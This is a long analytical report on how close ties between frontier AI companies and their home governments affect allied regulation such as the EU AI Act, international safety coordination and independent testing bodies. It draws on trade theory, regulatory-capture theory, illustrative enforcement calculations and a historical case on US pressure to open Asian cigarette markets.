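# When frontier AI companies serve national power: the effects on allied regulation, international safety coordination and independent evaluation

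## What it means for an AI company to serve national power

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google), and China has several, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. Governments now treat the strongest models as instruments of national power as well as commercial products. They help the companies abroad and make demands of them at home. A close partnership between company and government could undermine the outsiders who do much of the work of keeping models safe: regulators in allied countries, diplomats who negotiate common limits, and testers who look for dangerous capabilities. It could also help them, since a government with real influence over its companies can hold those companies to promises it makes to other states.

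Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that the leading AI companies long described their mission as work for humanity that would eventually need international governance. In Fried's view, that description no longer held after the events of the first half of 2026, and the open question became who exercises authority over the models.

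### Home governments, host countries and champions

A company's home government is the government of the country where it is based. A host country is one where people use the company's products and the authorities may want to regulate those products. This report focuses on host countries that are allies of the home government, such as the members of the European Union. Allies also depend on the home government for other things, especially defence and trade, so a dispute over AI rules usually spreads to other issues.

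No sharp line separates a frontier company from an ordinary one, but European law offers a rough marker. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU AI Act, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A fixed threshold becomes outdated as cheaper computing lets more models pass it, and the Commission must adjust it as the technology changes.

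A national champion is a company whose success its government treats as a national interest and promotes at home and abroad. Governments had national champions long before AI, and post-war France is the usual example. In 2018, China named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime "AI champions". A champion usually still seeks profit, so its aims can differ from its government's.

State-industry alignment is the degree to which a home government and its companies pursue shared aims and support each other, by choice or under compulsion. (In the technical sense, "alignment" is the separate problem of making an AI system behave as people intend.) The definition includes compulsion because a regulator in Brussels who loses access to a model is cut off whether the company volunteered or gave way. Whether the company acted willingly matters later, because a company that acted under duress has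 reason to seek support abroad, and may even welcome a foreign rule that limits what its own government can ask of it.

### Service in two directions

A government can help an AI company by threatening tariffs against a country whose rules cost the company money, sending diplomats to argue against a draft law, or promoting the company's exports. The company can also work for the government by supplying the armed forces, helping intelligence agencies, or withholding its products from people the government doesn't want to have them.

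Trade threats make it riskier for a host country to regulate the company, and denial of access makes it riskier to depend on it. The two pressures can reinforce each other, since successful export promotion leaves more foreign users who would suffer from a later cut-off. They can also conflict, because restricting a company's exports makes them harder to sell afterward. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that each increase in Washington's control over model releases makes open-source alternatives, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive abroad.

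### A scale of closeness

Relations between a government and its AI companies range from routine to very close, and there is at least a partial example of each level of closeness today.

1. Ordinary commercial diplomacy is the help that any exporter might expect from an embassy or a trade ministry. The American programme to export the country's "full technology stack, from chips to models to standards", which the US government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents, starts here but reaches further, because an ally that adopts the standards has adopted some of the rules too.
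2. In championing, the government takes the company's side against foreign rivals or rules, as when the US Commerce Department made resistance to foreign regulation one of the duties of its own AI testing unit.
3. Dependence on contracts means that one side can no longer easily do without the other. Anthropic moved towards this step in July 2025 when, as Fried recounts, it became the first frontier company with permission to run its models on classified US government networks.
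4. Compulsion begins where the company has no lawful way to refuse, as in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to its two newest models.
5. Ownership gives the state a share of the company itself, and for frontier AI companies it is still only talk.

Both the AI industry and the government have raised the idea of government ownership. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Three months later, President Trump told TIME magazine "I might. Maybe I could do that" about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government already holds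 a stake in the chip maker Intel. If Altman's proposal were adopted, the closest tie on the scale, government ownership, would have begun as a company's offer. The scale therefore measures how closely a company is tied to the government and gives little indication of whether the company was forced into that tie.

A company can have several kinds of relationship with its government at once. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was a supplier to classified networks, a party to a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and the target of an export control. Throughout, like every American AI company, it also benefited from its government's opposition to foreign rules.

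The Cairo Review proposes a different sequence of stages for the United States. It begins with visibility (reporting and testing), then moves to conditional permission for training or release, and then to operational integration with defence and intelligence work. Nationalisation follows only if those stages fail or a crisis intervenes. The article argues that "soft nationalization" is already happening, and that authority to release a model matters more than ownership. For China it prefers the term "state steering", because Beijing can already direct its companies through filing rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and a seizure might drive away the engineers who make them valuable. This usefully corrects the assumption that ownership is what matters, but the stages cover only the state's control over the company. They leave out a government using its power on a company's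 behalf, which may do the most harm to an ally trying to write its own rules.

### What European law demands of the companies

The EU AI Act is the most developed set of allied rules. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models covers models that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The European Commission's working test is whether training used more than 10^23 operations and whether the model can generate language, images or video. A company from outside the EU that places a model on the European market has the same duties as a European one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

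The European Commission's edition of *Article 53* sets out the basic duties of a provider, the company that puts a model on the market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

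"Systemic risk" means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it passes the 10^25 threshold or if the Commission designates it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model should not be classed this way. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model with adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

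These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations for the first year. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

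Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may run its own evaluation of a model when a company's documents leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows it to request that the provider come into compliance, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request or withholds access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in sales, the maximum is €3 billion. The provider has a right to be heard before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the sum.

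The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists now advises the Office, which adds expertise but not investigators.

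### The government testers

An evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The two public bodies that matter most here are not regulators, unlike the AI Office.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on frontier AI. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the Commerce Secretary announced the new name, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". After an executive order of September 2026 introduced "Super Intelligence" as the government's term for AI, the center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards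 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still produces technical work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's duties. The unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' systems and represents the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It therefore has a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an industry and to judge its safety. This creates a constant risk of regulatory capture, in which an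 overseer serves the industry instead of the public. The mandate alone does not show that capture has occurred, and companies may give more access to a tester they trust than to one they fear.

The British body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department. It was called the AI Safety Institute from its founding in 2023 until February 2025. Like CAISI, it began by relying on access that companies granted voluntarily. Unlike CAISI, it mostly tests models from another country, so it has less of a national industry to protect and less power over companies that stop cooperating.

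### From complaint to tariff

The home government's best-known legal tool against foreign rules is Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes the process. Any interested person, including a company, may petition the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade policy. The Trade Representative then has 45 days to decide whether to investigate, and can also open a case without a petition. The office publishes a notice, takes public comments, holds a hearing, and must ask the foreign government for consultations.

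It then decides whether the foreign practice burdens or restricts American commerce. If so, the United States must respond when the practice is also "unjustifiable" or breaks a trade agreement, and may respond when it is only "unreasonable or discriminatory". The decision is due within 12 months in cases that involve no trade agreement. The response can be a tariff, the withdrawal of trade concessions, or a binding deal in which the foreign government drops the practice or pays compensation. The response lapses after four years unless someone asks to continue it and a review follows.

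"Commerce" in the statute includes services and investment, so the statute can be used against a law on AI models as well as one on steel. By October 2026 the second Trump administration had opened six investigations, none into an AI safety law. The closest, against Brazil, covered digital trade, electronic payments and ethanol. It opened in July 2025 and ended in a 25% tariff a year later. An investigation can also put pressure on a government without a tariff taking effect. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration investigated taxes on digital services in 11 jurisdictions, and it immediately suspended its tariffs to allow negotiation.

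### Why the three effects hang together

Damage to allied rules, coordination between states or independent evaluation spreads to the other two. Under Article 93, the AI Office can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". If it cannot find independent experts, or if the experts cannot get access to the model, it cannot use that power. Independent evaluation also depends on regulation. CAISI sees only what companies agree to show it, whereas a company that refuses the AI Office risks a fine, so a tester's independence may depend on another country's law.

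To coordinate limits on a dangerous capability, two governments must agree on how to measure it and trust each other's measurements. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will read every safety standard as a possible tool of exclusion. A tester with a duty to promote its own country's industry gives Beijing more reason to read them that way. A government also needs some legal authority over its companies before it can promise anything on their behalf.

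Regulators are less exposed to retaliation when many countries share a rule, because punishing them all costs more than punishing one. But this protection has limits. One of the Section 301 cases of 2026 covered 60 economies at once, over imports made with forced labour, and ended in tariffs.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Nobody can rerun the past few years with the companies and governments further apart, so the evidence for or against these effects has to come from several imperfect sources. Economic and political theory can show that a result follows from certain incentives, but not how strong those incentives are in practice. Historical cases show step by step how pressure on an ally or a tester worked, but they over-represent open fights, because a rule that a government quietly never proposed leaves little trace. Statistics on many disputes can correct for some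 of this and give an average effect. Experiments on auditors can isolate a single cause, such as who pays for the audit, but they study industries other than AI. Official documents define powers and duties exactly but don't show how they are used. For example, CAISI's mandate proves that the government assigned it a task, but not how the staff carry it out. The events of 2025 and 2026 involve the right companies and governments, but they are few, the motives behind them overlap, and part of the record is classified, so they can show that something happened more often than they can show why.

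## Theory: how state backing changes what regulators and companies do

A regulator dealing with an ordinary foreign company has to consider whether the company will comply, go to court or leave the market. If the company's government backs it, the regulator must also consider how that government will react. Theories of trade, power and regulation, most of them older than the AI industry, help explain how this changes what the regulator and the company do.

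### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives countries power over each other. Both sides gain from trade, but each would lose that gain if its partner stopped trading, which gives the partner power over it. Hirschman called this the influence effect. The partner's power increases as the gain grows and as substitutes become harder to find.

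It is also lopsided. A small country might sell a third of its exports to a large neighbour, while those goods make up a tiny share of the neighbour's imports. Either government can end the trade, but doing so would hurt the small country much more. Hirschman's main example was Germany in the 1930s, which bought farm products from south-eastern Europe on terms the sellers could not get elsewhere. The economist Barry Eichengreen notes that a dominant state can arrange its trade this way on purpose. Economists ignored the book for decades and have recently gone back to it.

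Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested the idea on trade between 2001 and 2021. In their model, a dispute breaks out after countries have settled their trading plans, when it is too late to find other suppliers, and one country threatens to stop its exports in some sector. They measured power as the gap between two countries' dependence on each other's goods, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They compared this measure with 19 million recorded diplomatic events, from offers of cooperation to military threats. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, engagement and negotiation between them rose by 38.4% the following year, or by 18.8% measured at the median.

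This supports the claim that dependence leads governments to negotiate. It doesn't show which side conceded more, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks. The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the study also found the United States has less of this power than the size of its economy suggests, and China has more. But the measure is a poor guide to American pressure over AI rules. It captures threats to withhold exports, whereas a tariff exploits the target's need to sell, and the effects were strongest in physical goods such as chemicals and machinery. Hirschman's argument covers dependence on both imports and export markets.

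Dependent countries also try to reduce their dependence. Liu and Yang studied close elections that soured one country's relations with another, and found that the other country then shifted its trade to gain power, mostly by importing less from the country that had become hostile. Hirschman reached a similar view in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), which criticised his own earlier work. He argued that a dependent country has strong reason to escape the relationship and pays closer attention to it than the dominant country, which has many other concerns. A threat may therefore work for some years and still push an ally to build its own alternatives.

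### Why a government backs its companies

Hirschman explains why threats can work, but not why a government would make them to help a company. According to strategic trade theory, a government can gain by helping its own firm take profits from a foreign rival in an industry with a few large firms, where high profits persist. It has little to gain in an industry with many small competitors, because competition erodes the profits.

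*Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) uses Boeing and Airbus to illustrate how a subsidy can keep a foreign rival out of a market. Suppose the world market has room for only one maker of a certain aircraft. A firm that has the market to itself earns 50, but if both enter, each loses 5. Europe now promises Airbus a subsidy of 6 if it enters. Airbus will then earn 1 if Boeing enters and 56 if it doesn't, so it will enter either way. Boeing would lose 5 by entering, so it stays out. Europe has spent 6 to secure a profit of 50. The promise works only if Boeing believes it, so the government has to commit itself before the firms decide.

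The same reasoning holds in a market where both firms can make money. Let *x* be the home firm's exports, *y* the foreign firm's, *p(x + y)* the price, *c* the home firm's cost per unit and *s* a subsidy per unit. The home firm's profit is *x·p(x + y) − c·x + s·x*. The subsidy makes each extra unit more profitable, so the home firm expands, and the foreign firm cuts back because the larger supply lowers the price. For the country as a whole, the subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to the firm, so the national gain is *x·p(x + y) − c·x*. Spencer and Brander show that some positive subsidy raises this gain, because the profit taken from the rival exceeds the loss from the lower price.

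The other government can make the same calculation. In Spencer and Brander's second example, the two countries earn the following amounts after paying for any subsidy.

| | United States does not subsidise | United States subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| Europe does not subsidise | 25 each | Europe 5, United States 35 |
| Europe subsidises | Europe 35, United States 5 | 10 each |

Each country is better off subsidising whatever the other does, so both subsidise and each gets 10 instead of 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A binding agreement can get them out of it, and so can the expectation of dealing with each other again.

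A government can also help a firm by sparing it the cost of regulation. *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade* (Barrett, 1994) showed that governments may have reason to set weak environmental standards for industries that compete abroad, meaning standards under which cutting pollution further would cost less than the damage it prevents. Barrett found that a subsidy would be more efficient, because weak standards leave the country with the pollution. This objection is much weaker when a government fights a foreign rule, because most of the added risk falls on people in the host country. The company saves money, and the home government's taxpayers pay nothing. Fighting an ally's AI law may therefore look cheaper than a subsidy, at least until the ally responds.

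Spencer and Brander acknowledge that the theory has limits. If firms compete mainly by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy is usually a tax on exports rather than a subsidy. Governments rarely know an industry well enough to tell which case applies, and may end up helping declining firms with good political connections. Weakening the EU AI Act also helps an American company's European and Chinese rivals, since the Act binds them too. The motive to weaken such rules is strong only where the burden falls mainly on the home country's firms, as it can when a rule covers only the largest models.

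### Control of the hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks, such as those that carry payments and data, rather than the pairs of countries Hirschman studied. Many networks grow unevenly until a few hubs hold most of the connections. A state can exploit these hubs if it has legal authority over them and domestic institutions suited to using it. It can gather information that passes through the hubs (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from them (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman's two case studies, of the internet and of the SWIFT messaging system for international bank payments, fitted the argument. One of the two researchers told the Japan Economic Foundation that a great power also has to notice that the hubs are within its reach.

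The most capable AI models have some features of a hub. A few companies run them from their own data centres for customers worldwide, and several of those companies are subject to American law. The export control that made Anthropic suspend foreign access in June 2026 was a chokepoint in this sense. A government could in principle also use a provider's records to learn what foreign customers do with a model. Neither method works well on an openly released model, since a user who has downloaded it can run it without the developer.

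Allies control hubs of their own. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan that advanced AI chip production depends on. The Dutch firm ASML and Taiwan's TSMC are at least as hard for the United States to replace as American models are for Europe. This gives some American allies a strong counter-threat, but most of the countries that control these companies do not write the AI rules.

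### Capture, at home and through a foreign government

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971, treating regulation as something an industry can buy. The state can subsidise companies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and support prices, and politicians need votes and money. A company with a great deal at stake will organise and pay, while each member of the public loses too little to bother finding out. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In one test, he found that American states' weight limits for trucks tended to reflect the relative strength of the railways and of farmers who used trucks.

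On this theory, an industry often wants regulation, provided the rules suit it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the companies' 2025 submissions to the White House, which look much as Stigler would have expected. OpenAI warned against burdensome state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Either change would move authority from many distant regulators to one the companies know well. The submissions don't show, however, whether the companies got what they asked for.

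State backing changes Stigler's account in two ways. Officials who sincerely regard a company's success as a national interest will favour it without payment, so the usual signs of capture, such as donations or promises of jobs, may be missing. And a company with little influence over a regulator in Brussels can ask its own government to put pressure on the regulator's government. Stigler's theory explains much less when a government compels its companies. A tester might then lose its independence to politicians who want a particular finding, including one against a company that has displeased them.

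### The Brussels effect

European rules have often spread beyond Europe without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A global company adapts to strict EU rules to keep its European customers, then follows the same rules elsewhere because making one version of its product is cheaper than making two.

Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to abandon. The regulator must have the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules. The regulator must also want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as European consumers, not capital. Finally, it must be impractical for companies to split their business and follow the rules only in Europe.

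Threats from a home government do the most damage to a regulator's will and capacity. A parliament may still favour a strict law in principle but reject it if it would bring a tariff on cars. An authority may have the legal power to fine companies but not use it, and companies soon notice. Retaliation has little direct effect on how many consumers Europe has or where they live. But if the home government uses an export control to forbid a company to serve Europe, the size of the European market no longer influences the decision, because the company isn't the one making it.

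Whether companies can split their business by region depends partly on the technology. A developer usually trains a large model once for the whole world, so duties about training data or tests before release are hard to confine to one region. Filters on the model's answers are easy to vary by country. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules about how companies build a model and weakest for rules about what the finished product may do. A home government could also push companies to split, for example by penalising those that apply foreign rules to its citizens.

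### When does a regulator give up?

A small calculation brings these ideas together. All the figures in it are illustrative. Let *B* be the benefit to a host country of enforcing a rule, *p* the chance that the home government retaliates, and *R* the cost of the retaliation. The regulator enforces only if

*B > p × R*.

If the benefit *B* is 10 and the cost of retaliation *R* is 100, the regulator gives up once the probability of retaliation *p* passes 10%, so it can give up even when there is almost a 90% chance that the threat is empty. The threshold is this low because the benefit is confined to one area of policy, while retaliation can hit the whole economy.

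Enforcing together can raise this threshold a great deal. Suppose that five countries each gain 10, and retaliation still costs 100 in total but falls on them evenly. Each then risks losing 20, so enforcement is worthwhile up to a 50% chance of retaliation. If the home government can impose the full 100 on each of them, enforcing together doesn't raise the threshold. It can even lower the threshold if the home government concentrates its retaliation on one country, and a clever government will choose the one with the most to lose. Suppose the five share a single benefit of 10, so that each gets 2, and one of them faces the whole 100. That country wants to stop once the chance of retaliation passes 2%, and if it has a veto, the others must stop as well.

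A credible threat to hit back works mainly by lowering *p*, the chance of retaliation. If it cuts *p* from 30% to 8%, the expected cost falls from 30 to 8, and enforcement is worthwhile. But if deterrence fails, hitting back raises the cost of the fight. If that cost rises from 100 to 150, the highest risk at which enforcement is worthwhile drops to 6.7%, so a remaining risk of 8% is too high. Threats to retaliate therefore help only a government that can make them credible enough to prevent most fights.

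Dependence on the company's models adds another possible loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that enforcement leads to a cut-off, and that a cut-off would mean a loss of 50 for the host country. The expected loss is 5, half the enforcement benefit of 10, so the tolerable chance of a tariff falls from 10% to 5%. At a 20% chance of a cut-off, the regulator gives up enforcement even if it expects no tariff. Dependence can also strengthen the case for enforcement, because a country that uses AI in its hospitals and power grid gains more from making it safe. If the benefit doubles to 20 while the chance of a cut-off stays at 10%, the tolerable chance of a tariff rises to 15%.

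| Situation (illustrative) | Enforcement stops when the chance of retaliation passes |
|---|---|
| One country alone | 10% |
| Five countries, each gaining 10, share the retaliation evenly | 50% |
| Five countries share a benefit of 10, and retaliation hits one | 2% for that country |
| Counter-retaliation makes a fight half as expensive again | 6.7% |
| A 10% chance of losing models worth 50 | 5% |
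| The same, with twice the benefit from enforcement | 15% |

If compliance costs a company 3 and the fine is 30, it complies as long as the chance of enforcement is above 10%. Its government's threats lower that chance, so the company can stop complying before any regulator has dropped a case.

Real regulators have more than two options. They can delay, ask for a small change, or choose a fine too low to provoke retaliation. They may also refuse to give in because one concession invites the next demand, a concern that amounts to a larger *B*. Governments seldom know the chance of retaliation to within ten percentage points, so the useful lesson is which way each factor pushes their decisions.

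### Does racing by deregulation harm the racers?

Politicians and companies in several countries argue that strict safety rules must wait until their side has won the AI race. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as national security policy. Abiri disputes the three premises it depends on: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

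Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On a public site where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used exam of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within about a year. Knowledge spreads through published models, theft and researchers who change jobs. Falling costs also help the followers, with the price of using a model of a given quality dropping 280-fold in two years.

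These figures stop in early 2025, and they overstate the convergence. When the best models approach full marks on an exam, the gap between their scores has to narrow, even if one model is still far better at harder work. A lead of a few months could also be valuable if a company can use its current model to build the next one faster. Abiri provides good evidence that leads are short, but much less evidence that short leads are worthless.

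The evidence that regulation places little burden on companies is weaker. One example is a British scheme that let financial firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Another is US drug regulation, where the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both examples compare faster regulation with slower regulation, so they don't show how companies would fare with none. Abiri also concedes that American banking reform after the financial crisis cost the industry over $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks.

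Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models clear official review within weeks, but also that a security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. If leads last only months, as Abiri argues, a six-month delay could easily decide who is ahead. The argument then depends on the third premise, that being ahead doesn't make a country safer.

Abiri's case is strongest here, because a country that waives safety rules also endangers its own people. It exposes them to AI-assisted cyberattacks and disinformation, later perhaps to biological weapons, and in the long run to systems that nobody controls. Spencer and Brander's table can show how this could change a country's choice, if we treat waiving the rules as a form of subsidy and subtract a harm *h* from the payoff of any country that does it. If the other country keeps its rules, waiving yields 35 − *h* and keeping them yields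 25. If the other country waives its rules, waiving yields 10 − *h* and keeping them yields 5. When *h* is above 10, keeping the rules is the better choice whatever the other country does. When *h* is below 5, the prisoner's dilemma remains. When *h* is between 5 and 10, each country wants to waive its rules only if the other keeps them.

Abiri in effect claims that *h* is large, and that a country should therefore regulate for its own sake, even without a treaty. Defenders of racing can answer that *h* should include only harm the country could have avoided. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, restraint at home prevents little. That reply is fairly persuasive for biological weapons, where one reckless developer anywhere may be enough to cause the harm. It is less persuasive for accidents at home or the theft of a model from a badly protected laboratory, where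 domestic rules clearly reduce the country's own risk. Neither side has measured *h*, so Abiri has shown that deregulation can be self-defeating, but not that it always is.

### The case for closeness

A government that is close to its AI companies can do things for safety that no outsider can, such as learning of a training run before it starts. Outside testers often see a model only shortly before its release, or after it. Belfield describes how a duty to notify the government of training runs could grow into a risk assessment and eventually a requirement for approval. The government could enforce these rules effectively by denying advanced chips to any company that refused to comply.

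Some of the work of testing and securing AI models requires knowledge that only the state has, and outsiders without clearance would be of little use for it, however independent they were. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester may need classified information about weapons. According to Abiri, OpenAI asked the US government for classified threat intelligence in its 2025 submission. On protection against theft, Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In September 2024 no AI company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. To withstand a hostile state, companies may need help from intelligence agencies.

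Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would build the most advanced models together. He compares it with separate company projects and a purely national one. He ranks the allied project first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse, second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. He offers these rankings as his own judgments and as a contribution to an open debate.

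Rival companies rank lower on safety because they must satisfy investors before their money runs out, and because others bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. A joint project with a comfortable lead could stop and test. Its members would have to show each other evidence, which makes it harder for one leader to take a reckless decision in secret. An adversary would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project with so many participants.

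Abiri disputes the premise of a comfortable lead. If rivals catch up within months, the joint project will feel much of the pressure that companies feel now. The allies' influence is also uncertain. Belfield expects that the US government would consult them but make the final decisions, so their real power would come from the threat to withdraw their chips, talent and energy. He concedes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. In the enforcement example, these allies' *R* is enormous. Belfield also notes that Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

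A joint project would also leave fewer outsiders to check it. Belfield separately proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would both spread the benefits of AI and monitor safety. He regards the combination as a strength because access to the technology gives states a reason to accept inspection. That reasoning is fair for an agency with many members whose interests differ, but it applies less well to a national tester that answers to a single government that wants its own companies to win.

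### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories predict the same visible events. Capture and useful closeness both involve frequent meetings between companies and testers, shared staff and friendly statements. They differ after a bad test result, when a captured tester softens the finding or keeps quiet, whereas a government using its influence for safety delays the model, even if this hurts its champion. Successful threats are also hard to see, because no tariff follows when the regulator gives in. Delayed investigations, narrower laws and unusually small fines are better signs of pressure than the number of tariffs, though each can have other causes.

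| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade dependence | The most exposed allies give way first, then reduce their dependence | Exposed and well-protected allies enforce their rules alike |
| Strategic trade | Governments fight hardest against rules that mainly burden their own firms, and rivals copy them | Governments resist evenly shared burdens just as hard |
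| Control of hubs | Governments cut access or gather information where their law reaches a hub | Users replace a lost model quickly and cheaply |
| Capture | Testers and regulators go easier on home companies than on foreign ones | A tester publishes damaging findings about a home company and its government acts on them |
| Brussels effect | Companies apply EU rules worldwide where separate versions are expensive | Companies confine even rules about training to Europe |
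| Enforcement threshold | Enforcement weakens as threats grow, and recovers when allies act together or can hit back | Enforcement stays the same as threats rise and fall |
| Mutually assured deregulation | Countries that drop safety rules gain no lasting lead and suffer more harm at home | A country gains a lasting lead without added harm |
| Closeness as an aid to safety | Closer ties bring deeper tests and real limits on dangerous models | Governments gain access and use it only for promotion or political control |

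## Historical cases: governments that fought allied rules for their companies

The enforcement calculations above used invented figures, so they can't show how often regulators give way. Past disputes offer some evidence. In each of the five below, a home government sided with its companies against rules that other countries, mostly allies, had made or planned.

These five cases probably make regulators look braver than they usually are, because open fights are more likely to become famous. Four of the five also involve the European Union, whose market few global companies can afford to leave, so smaller countries may do much worse.

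### Cigarettes in Asia

In the early 1980s Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand largely kept out foreign cigarettes through high tariffs, discriminatory taxes and limits on marketing and distribution. Thailand in practice banned imports. State monopolies supplied smokers in these markets. The barriers protected revenue and jobs more than health, though they also kept out foreign tobacco companies that were very experienced at advertising.

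American companies wanted these markets because their home market was shrinking. *Trade and Health Issues* (1990), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that American cigarette consumption had fallen 17% since 1981. After failing for years to get in on their own, the companies turned to the US Trade Representative, who opened Section 301 cases against all four governments, two of them after petitions from the companies' export association. The US government was already inclined to act because of growing trade deficits with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. By 1988 all three had agreed to open their markets. The American share of the Japanese market rose from 3% to over 13% within a few years.

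Washington helped the tobacco companies through its ordinary trade process, and GAO found no sign that the Trade Representative favoured tobacco over other products. Officials treated cigarettes like any other legal export and said they had to act on any legally sound petition. The health department had no part in making trade policy. Trade officials did invite it into the Thai case, but it declined because it saw cigarette exports as a trade matter. As a result, no one in the process was responsible for considering how the exports would affect people's health.

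Opening the markets probably increased smoking substantially. *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia*, by Chaloupka and Laixuthai, uses yearly data from ten Asian countries, including the four that opened their markets. It finds that smokers switched from the monopolies' brands to American ones, and estimates that consumption per person in the four countries in 1991 was nearly 10% higher than it would have been if the markets had stayed closed. The statistical model controls for lasting differences between countries, so the estimate depends on how each country changed over time.

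That estimate has weaknesses. Thailand had been open for only about a year. GAO also attributed increased smoking in some Asian countries to rapidly rising incomes and to more women taking jobs. If such changes were stronger in the four countries than in the other six, and the model did not account for them, the estimate is too high. But the mechanism is plausible, since GAO observed that cigarette advertising increased and became more sophisticated once the markets opened. Consumption then rose in Taiwan and South Korea, while Japan's smoking rate kept falling slowly.

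When Thailand didn't settle, the United States challenged its ban on cigarette imports under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. Thailand defended the ban as a health measure, arguing that foreign competition would increase smoking and that American cigarettes might contain more harmful additives. The United States replied that sales of Thai cigarettes had grown by 2.6% a year between 1979 and 1988.

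In GATT's *Thailand* (1990), a three-member panel accepted that smoking was a serious danger and that countries could put health ahead of trade. But a measure that broke the trade rules had to be "necessary", which meant that the country had no reasonable alternative that broke them less. The panel found that Thailand had several alternatives, including making every manufacturer disclose ingredients, outlawing the harmful ones, forbidding all cigarette advertising, and using its monopoly to restrict supply and raise prices. Thailand could keep a general advertising ban even if it favoured the familiar Thai brands over newcomers, because advertising might create demand.

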